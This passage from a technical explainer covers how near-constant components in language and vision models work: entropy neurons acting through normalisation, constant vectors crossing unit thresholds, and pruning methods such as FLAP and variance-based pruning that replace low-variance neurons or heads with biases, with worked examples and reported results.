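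The same constant lowers confidence less on inputs where the rest of the stream is longer. If the rest has length 96, adding the constant of length 40 gives a total length of 104, so the logits keep 92% of their size and the probability in the example falls only to 0.86.

Entropy neurons use this route. They are in the last MLP layer and have unusually long output vectors that barely affect the logits directly. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over tokens. According to Stolfo and colleagues, Katz and Belinkov had speculated that such neurons act as regularisers that add a constant bias to the residual stream.

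To test how these neurons work, Stolfo and colleagues set a neuron in GPT-2-small to its mean activation over 25,600 tokens of web text and measured the average absolute change in loss, once letting the final normalisation's divisor change and once holding it at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, holding the divisor fixed removed much of the effect, and nearly all of it for some. This is direct evidence that the entropy neurons act through normalisation.

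A singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix shows why entropy neurons have little direct effect on the logits. It ranks the directions of the residual stream by how strongly the matrix responds to them. In GPT-2-small, the response is almost zero from about the 755th of the 768 directions onwards, and all six entropy neurons write almost entirely into these last directions. Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in larger GPT-2 and Pythia models, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2-7B.

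An entropy neuron's output thus has a fixed direction, but its length varies, and this variation affects how confident the model's predictions are. On sequences of 100 tokens repeated once, GPT-2-small can predict the repetition with high confidence. Capping one entropy neuron during the repetition at its average activation over the first 100 tokens reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%. The neuron normally makes predictions less confident, which raises the loss slightly when the model is right and prevents very large losses when it would otherwise be confidently wrong.

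These results suggest that the neuron is more than a bias, but they don't measure the effect of its mean, which stays in place throughout. Normalisation depends on the length of the residual stream, whether that length comes from a varying output or a fixed one. A large constant in these directions would therefore lower the model's confidence in the same way, but not selectively.

### Moving later units across their thresholds

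As noted earlier, a constant can switch a later unit on for some inputs and leave it off for others. This can determine which differences between inputs the unit responds to. Take a residual stream of two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and a ReLU unit that computes

max(0, h₁ − h₂ − 1)

An earlier component adds (3, 0) on every input. The table leaves out normalisation.

| Input | Stream without the constant | Response without it | Response with it |
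|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 2) | 0 | 2 |
| B | (1, 6) | 0 | 0 |
| C | (4, 1) | 2 | 5 |

Without the constant, the unit responds identically to A and B, so later components that read only this unit can't distinguish them. With the constant, the responses are 2 and 0. The constant carries no information about the input, but it lets the unit pass information already in the stream to later layers.

Gröger and colleagues derive the general rule. Let G be everything the model computes after the vector b enters the stream, and h(x) the stream on input x. For a small multiple of b, the effect on G's output is proportional to

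J(h(x)) b

where J is the matrix of G's derivatives at h(x). If G were linear, J would be the same everywhere, and the constant would have the same effect on every input. Activation functions, softmax and normalisation make J depend on h(x), so two inputs can respond differently to the same vector. The formula describes small additions only. On input A, the unit's derivative is zero because the unit is off, and the formula would predict no effect, but an addition of 3 is large enough to cross the threshold.

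Their experiments show how much the effect of an added constant can depend on the input. Some shift adapters had to make a model repeat its input, return the input's last word, or repeat the input only when a condition held. These adapters had an average exact-match score of 0.87 across the 18 models, even though they add the same vectors for every input. The differences between answers must therefore come from how the frozen model processes the input together with those vectors.

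The effect also depends on what the later layers can already do. Gröger and colleagues trained shift adapters on checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B to make the model write in each of 42 scripts and other writing systems. At the 9-billion-token checkpoint, shift adapters succeeded for only 7 or 8 of them, while LoRA succeeded for at least 40. At the 105-billion-token checkpoint, shift adapters succeeded for 38 to 41. The adapters were trained separately at each checkpoint, so the comparison doesn't track one fixed vector, but it suggests that a constant can only bring out an ability the model already has.

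The size of the constant matters too. Across the nine behaviours tested, which included these tasks and the traits above, adapters typically kept at least 90% of their gain when scaled to between 0.80 and 1.34 times their trained length. They lost half of it at 0.61 times and at 1.86 times. We would expect a loss in both directions if a larger constant pushes units past thresholds they should not cross, but a larger constant also takes up more of the normalised stream, which could also reduce the gain. None of these results identifies the units involved, so the evidence for thresholds is indirect. Recording each later unit's input with and without the constant would show how many units it switches on or off, and on which inputs.

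### Cancelling another constant

Suppose one component always writes (8, 0) and a later one always writes (−7, 0). Together they add only (1, 0) to what the final layers read. Removing either component alone shifts the residual stream by 7 or 8, so zero ablation could make both look essential, even though removing both shifts it by only 1. But the layers between the two components read the full (8, 0), so removing both could disrupt those layers even if it barely affects the final ones.

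Neither the CLIP tests nor the experiments with entropy neurons and shift adapters test for such pairs. The closest case is a token frequency neuron in Pythia-410M that Stolfo and colleagues examined. When its activation rises, it lowers the logits of common tokens and raises those of rare ones. This moves the predictions closer to the real token frequencies, because the model otherwise tends to predict common tokens too often. The neuron therefore counteracts an average tendency of the rest of the model, but its activation varies, and the experiment doesn't show whether that tendency comes from another component's constant output.

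A direct test would be to subtract each suspected component's mean output separately, then subtract both together. If subtracting both does much less damage than subtracting either one, the constants were largely cancelling each other.

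## Replacing a near-constant component with a bias

If a component's output hardly varies, engineers can delete the component and add its mean output to the model as a bias. This makes mean ablation permanent, and the resulting model is smaller and faster. It is also a harder test than ablating one component at a time, which leaves all the others intact and able to compensate. Engineers who prune a model (remove parts of it to save computation) usually delete thousands of neurons and many heads together, which can include the components that would have compensated.

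### Folding a mean into the next bias

An MLP layer computes a vector of activations h, multiplies it by a matrix W and adds a bias b. Neuron j contributes its activation hⱼ times wⱼ, the j-th column of W. If mⱼ is the neuron's mean activation, then

hⱼ wⱼ = mⱼ wⱼ + (hⱼ − mⱼ) wⱼ

The term mⱼwⱼ is the same for every input, so it can move into the bias:

b′ = b + mⱼ wⱼ

One can then delete column j, along with the weights that computed hⱼ. The layer's output is now off by (hⱼ − mⱼ)wⱼ, which has an average squared length of

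variance of hⱼ × |wⱼ|²

This is the neuron's average squared deviation in the residual stream.

For example, let W have the rows (1, 0, 2) and (3, 1, −1), and let b be (1, 0). The third activation is 4.9 on half the inputs and 5.1 on the other half, so its mean is 5. Its column in W is (2, −1), so the new bias is (1, 0) + 5 × (2, −1) = (11, −5). On an input with activations (1, 2, 5.1), the original layer writes (12.2, −0.1) and the smaller one writes (12, 0). The error is (0.2, −0.1). Its squared length is 0.05, which equals the activation's variance, 0.01, times the column's squared length, 5.

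The same step works for an attention head's internal vector, because the output projection is linear.

The errors from removing several neurons add up as vectors. If each of 100 neurons leaves an error with an average squared length of 0.01, the total error's average squared length is 1 when the errors are unrelated, but 100 when they are identical on every input.

### FLAP

*Fluctuation-based Adaptive Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) introduces FLAP, a pruning method built on this step. FLAP's fluctuation score multiplies the variance of an activation by the squared length of its outgoing column, which is the error derived above, apart from scaling. FLAP removes the neurons with the lowest scores and folds their means into the bias. It scores each attention head by summing the scores of the head's columns.

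The weights can change which neuron FLAP removes first. Suppose the second activation in the example is 1.8 or 2.2, which gives it a variance of 0.04. Its column is (0, 1), so its score is 0.04, compared with 0.05 for the third activation. FLAP would remove the second neuron first, although the third has the lower variance.

A component can have a low FLAP score without having a high constant share. An activation that alternates between 99 and 101 has a constant share of 0.9999 and a variance of 1. One that alternates between −0.1 and 0.1 has a constant share of 0 and a variance of 0.01, so FLAP would remove it first if their weight columns were equal. FLAP can therefore remove components that are nearly inactive as well as ones that act as biases.

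FLAP also standardises the scores within each layer, separately for attention and MLP, before applying one threshold to the whole model. It can therefore remove a neuron whose activation varies a lot if other neurons' activations in the same layer vary more.

An and colleagues compared FLAP with Wanda-sp, which ranks columns by the size of their weights and activations and adds no bias. The table gives perplexity on WikiText2, a collection of Wikipedia text.

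| Share pruned | LLaMA-7B, FLAP | LLaMA-7B, Wanda-sp | LLaMA-65B, FLAP | LLaMA-65B, Wanda-sp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.62 | 12.62 | 8.21 | 8.21 |
| 20% | 14.62 | 22.12 | 9.79 | 11.76 |
| 30% | 17.62 | 38.88 | 10.90 | 14.64 |
| 50% | 31.80 | 366.43 | 15.30 | 42.85 |

FLAP did much better, but even at 20% pruning its perplexity was clearly worse than the original model's, so the discarded variation had some value. On seven multiple-choice tests, LLaMA-7B's average accuracy fell from 63.25% to 62.08% at 20% and to 50.37% at 50%. Wanda-sp scored 63.35% at 20%, slightly above the unpruned model, despite its worse perplexity. Evidently, a model can get much worse at predicting text without losing accuracy on such tests.

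The biases account for part of FLAP's advantage. When An and colleagues ran FLAP on LLaMA-7B with and without them, the biases lowered perplexity, and they helped more when more of the model was pruned. In another comparison, at 50% pruning, every version included the biases, and the version that used Wanda-sp's ranking and spread the cuts evenly over the model had a perplexity of 84.79. If the Wanda-sp model in the table also had evenly spread cuts, the biases alone lowered perplexity from 366 to 85.

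The fluctuation score also depended on how the cuts were distributed, giving 31.80 with FLAP's distribution and 57.57 with evenly spread cuts. With FLAP's distribution, variance alone gave 33.33, and Wanda-sp's ranking, which doesn't measure variation, did nearly as well at 34.09. FLAP's success is therefore only weak evidence that the parts it removes are especially constant.

### Pruning by variance alone

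*Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks* (Berisha, Mehnert and Condurache, 2025) uses a simpler procedure that applies only to MLP neurons. It records the mean and variance of each neuron's activation, removes the neurons with the lowest variance across the whole network, and folds their means into the next layer's bias. The paper calls variance the optimal criterion for choosing which neurons to replace with their means. This holds for the error in the activations, but the error in the layer's output also depends on the outgoing weights, as in the example above.

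The table shows results for DeiT-Base, a vision transformer that classifies ImageNet pictures. Fine-tuning trained the pruned model for 10 epochs (passes through the training data) to imitate the original.

| MLP neurons removed | Reduction in model size | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 81.73% | – |
| 10% | 7% | 81.54% | 81.72% |
| 20% | 13% | 80.87% | 81.76% |
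| 30% | 20% | 78.97% | 81.68% |
| 40% | 26% | 75.78% | 81.55% |
| 50% | 33% | 66.40% | 80.99% |

Removing 20% of the neurons made the model 1.11 times as fast. Removing 55% made it 1.44 times as fast and 36% smaller, with a final accuracy of 80.67%.

Accuracy before fine-tuning is a better indication of whether the variation is dispensable, because fine-tuning changes the remaining weights, so other neurons can compensate for the missing ones. By that measure, the variation in the first fifth of the neurons was nearly dispensable for this task, but the variation in half of them was not. Some other networks depended on it much more. The accuracy of ConvNeXt-Tiny, which relies more heavily on its MLP layers, fell from 82.90% to 16.80% at a pruning rate of 50%, although fine-tuning brought it back to 81.30%.

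Berisha and colleagues also removed half of DeiT-Base's neurons without folding in their means, which amounts to zero ablation, as in the test that zeroed inactive heads. Accuracy before fine-tuning was 26.04%, compared with 66.40% when the means were folded in. Both models lack the same variation, so the constants alone account for the difference of 40 percentage points. After fine-tuning, the gap was only 0.37 points, probably because training can find suitable biases.

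Accuracy also depends on where the variance is measured, and was only 0.43% when the neurons were ranked by variance before the activation function. GELU maps all negative inputs to a narrow range near zero, so a neuron whose input varies between −10 and −5 has an almost constant output. A ranking based on inputs would keep that neuron and could remove one whose output varies more.

### Which texts make a component look constant

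The means and variances come from a small set of calibration texts, so the choice of texts can change what a pruning method removes. An and colleagues pruned LLaMA-7B by half with two different calibration sets. Average accuracy was 50.37% with C4, a collection of web pages, and 48.33% with WikiText2. They consider this difference insignificant, but the gap was larger on HellaSwag, where accuracy was 52.14% with C4 and 43.68% with WikiText2.

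Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Structured Pruning for Large Language Models with Multi-Domain Calibration*, modified FLAP by calibrating on a mixture of Wikipedia articles, web pages, code and mathematics. They also pruned in several steps, remeasuring the means and variances after each one. Remeasuring helps because replacing early neurons with constants changes what later layers receive. A later neuron that varied only because an early one did becomes constant once the early one is replaced, and its old mean may be wrong too.

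The next table gives average accuracy on six commonsense tests. All three methods used the mixed calibration set.

| Model | Share pruned | Wanda-sp | FLAP | Iterative method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (intact: 62.21%) | 25% | 48.56% | 48.24% | 50.10% |
| | 50% | 31.85% | 32.30% | 34.49% |
| Qwen2.5-14B (intact: 65.42%) | 25% | 51.00% | 53.12% | 53.94% |
| | 50% | 32.09% | 31.74% | 37.35% |
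| Qwen2.5-32B (intact: 65.04%) | 25% | 55.10% | 58.21% | 60.06% |
| | 50% | 34.56% | 36.59% | 46.65% |

Since guessing would score about 33% on average, most of the models pruned by half had lost nearly all of their ability on these tests. Only the 32B model pruned in steps stayed well above chance. The number of steps hardly affected perplexity at 25% pruning. At 50% pruning, FLAP raised the 14B model's perplexity to 1,362, while the iterative method kept it at 23.7 in one experiment and about 44 in another.

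Mixing texts from different domains made less difference than repeating the measurement. On the 14B model at 25%, the iterative method scored 53.96% with single-domain texts and 53.94% with mixed texts. At 50%, mixed texts raised the average from 35.90% to 37.35%. On the 32B model, they raised it by 1.1 points at 25% and 1.5 points at 50%.

Accuracy on some individual tests also changed more than these averages did. In the 14B model at 25%, the mixture raised accuracy on PIQA from 71.16% to 74.97% but lowered it on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 28.0% to 24.6%. None of the six tests involves writing code or solving mathematical problems, so the results don't show whether calibrating on code and mathematics preserves those skills.

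Another problem with the formula that Wu and colleagues give for combining domains is that it averages the variances within each domain but leaves out the differences between the domains' means, which are the between-group part of the three-part split described earlier. Suppose an activation is always 1 on prose and always 9 on code, with equal amounts of each. Its variance within each domain is zero, so the formula gives it a score of zero and makes it one of the first to be replaced with a bias. The bias would hold it at 5, which is wrong by 4 on every input. Pooling the texts before computing the variance would avoid this mistake, since the pooled variance is 16.

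### Rare inputs and accumulated errors

When a pruned model does as well as the original without fine-tuning, the variation that pruning removed was, as a whole, dispensable for the tasks tested. It may still matter on rare inputs, which an average can hide. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on 999 of 1,000 inputs and 15 on the other. Its variance is about 0.1, while a neuron that alternates between 4.5 and 5.5 has a variance of 0.25. If their columns are equal, a variance-based pruning method would remove the first neuron before the second, and replacing its activation with the mean would cause an error of almost 10 on the unusual input.

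Small errors can also add up. In DeiT-Base, the lowest-variance neurons, nearly 60% of the total, account for only 10% of the variance. Removing the lowest-variance half therefore discarded less than 10% of the variance, but accuracy fell by 15 points. The loss accelerated as more neurons were removed, from 0.2 points for the first 10% of neurons to more than nine points between 40% and 50%.

*COEC* (Yu, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compares FLAP's biases with a correction that depends on the input, made by rotating and rescaling the remaining weights. The comparison covers six language models from the Llama and Qwen families, with the same columns removed for both methods. At 10% and 20% pruning, the biases gave lower perplexity in five of the six models. At 30%, the adjusted weights gave lower perplexity in all six, with the largest improvement from 11.89 to 10.86 in Llama-3.1-8B. Yu and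 colleagues explain that a bias corrects the small shift left by mild pruning but can't correct errors that change with the input.

A neuron that varies can still be removable, because other neurons may carry the same information. If neuron A's activation is always twice neuron B's, deleting A and adding twice its column in the next weight matrix to B's column introduces no error. *GRAIL* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of redundancy by predicting the removed neurons' activations from the remaining ones with linear regression and building the prediction into the next matrix.

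When Tang and colleagues added this step to FLAP in LLaMA-2-7B, perplexity on WikiText2 fell from 6.01 to 5.88 with 10% of the model removed and from 16.67 to 13.45 with 50% removed. Restoring part of the lost variation improved the model's predictions, so FLAP's constants had discarded something useful. On question answering with 50% removed, accuracy rose on two of six tests, fell on three and stayed the same on one. Tang and colleagues warn that the method is sensitive to changes in the distribution of activations, and a mean taken from calibration texts has the same weakness.

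### Constant attention weights

A head with constant attention weights doesn't necessarily write a constant output. Suppose a head always gives half of its attention to each of two tokens. If their projected values on one text are (2, 0) and (0, 4), it writes (1, 2). On another text, where the projected values are (6, 0) and (0, 2), it writes (3, 1).

*How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (Hassid, Peng and colleagues, 2022) tested constant attention with a method called PAPA, which averages each head's attention matrix over the training texts for a task and uses that average for every input. The head then gives a fixed weight to each position, but what it writes still depends on the tokens in the text, as with the mean-field replacement in Pythia.

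They applied PAPA to two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. After replacing the matrices, they froze the model and trained a small classifier on its internal vectors for each of six English tasks. Replacing every attention matrix lowered scores by an average of 8% relative to the original model. Replacing half of them, starting with the heads that seemed to depend least on the input, rarely caused a major drop.

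For RoBERTa-base, Hassid and colleagues also set all the attention weights to zero, so the heads passed on nothing from any token. The tasks in the table use different measures, but a perfect score is 1 on each.

| Task | Original attention | Average attention | Zero attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Paraphrase detection (MRPC) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
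| Sentiment (SST-2) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Inference between sentences (MNLI) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Finding names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

The loss averaged 8% but was much larger on CoLA, where the score fell by about a third. The average also includes tasks that hardly need attention, such as paraphrase detection, where even zero attention lowered the score by only 0.05. Finding names is a more informative task because fixed weights preserved nearly all of the performance, while zero attention lost much of it. The heads were therefore supplying something useful even though their weights no longer responded to the text.

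The models depended more on variable attention when they had to predict hidden words, the task BERT and RoBERTa were trained on. Replacing all the matrices raised the logarithm of perplexity by 1 to 1.5 in the base versions of the three models, but by only 0.44 in ELECTRA, which learned a different task. Hassid and colleagues take this as a sign that the larger drop comes from specialising in word prediction. But ELECTRA was also much worse at predicting words to begin with, so it had less to lose. Across the six tasks, the models with the best original scores lost the most from constant attention.

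Constant attention also saves less computation than a constant output. The head no longer needs queries or keys, but it still has to compute a value for each token and average the values. A bias replaces all of that with a single addition. PAPA's results don't show how many heads could be replaced with a bias. Finding out would require fixing each head's whole output at its mean and repeating the six tasks.
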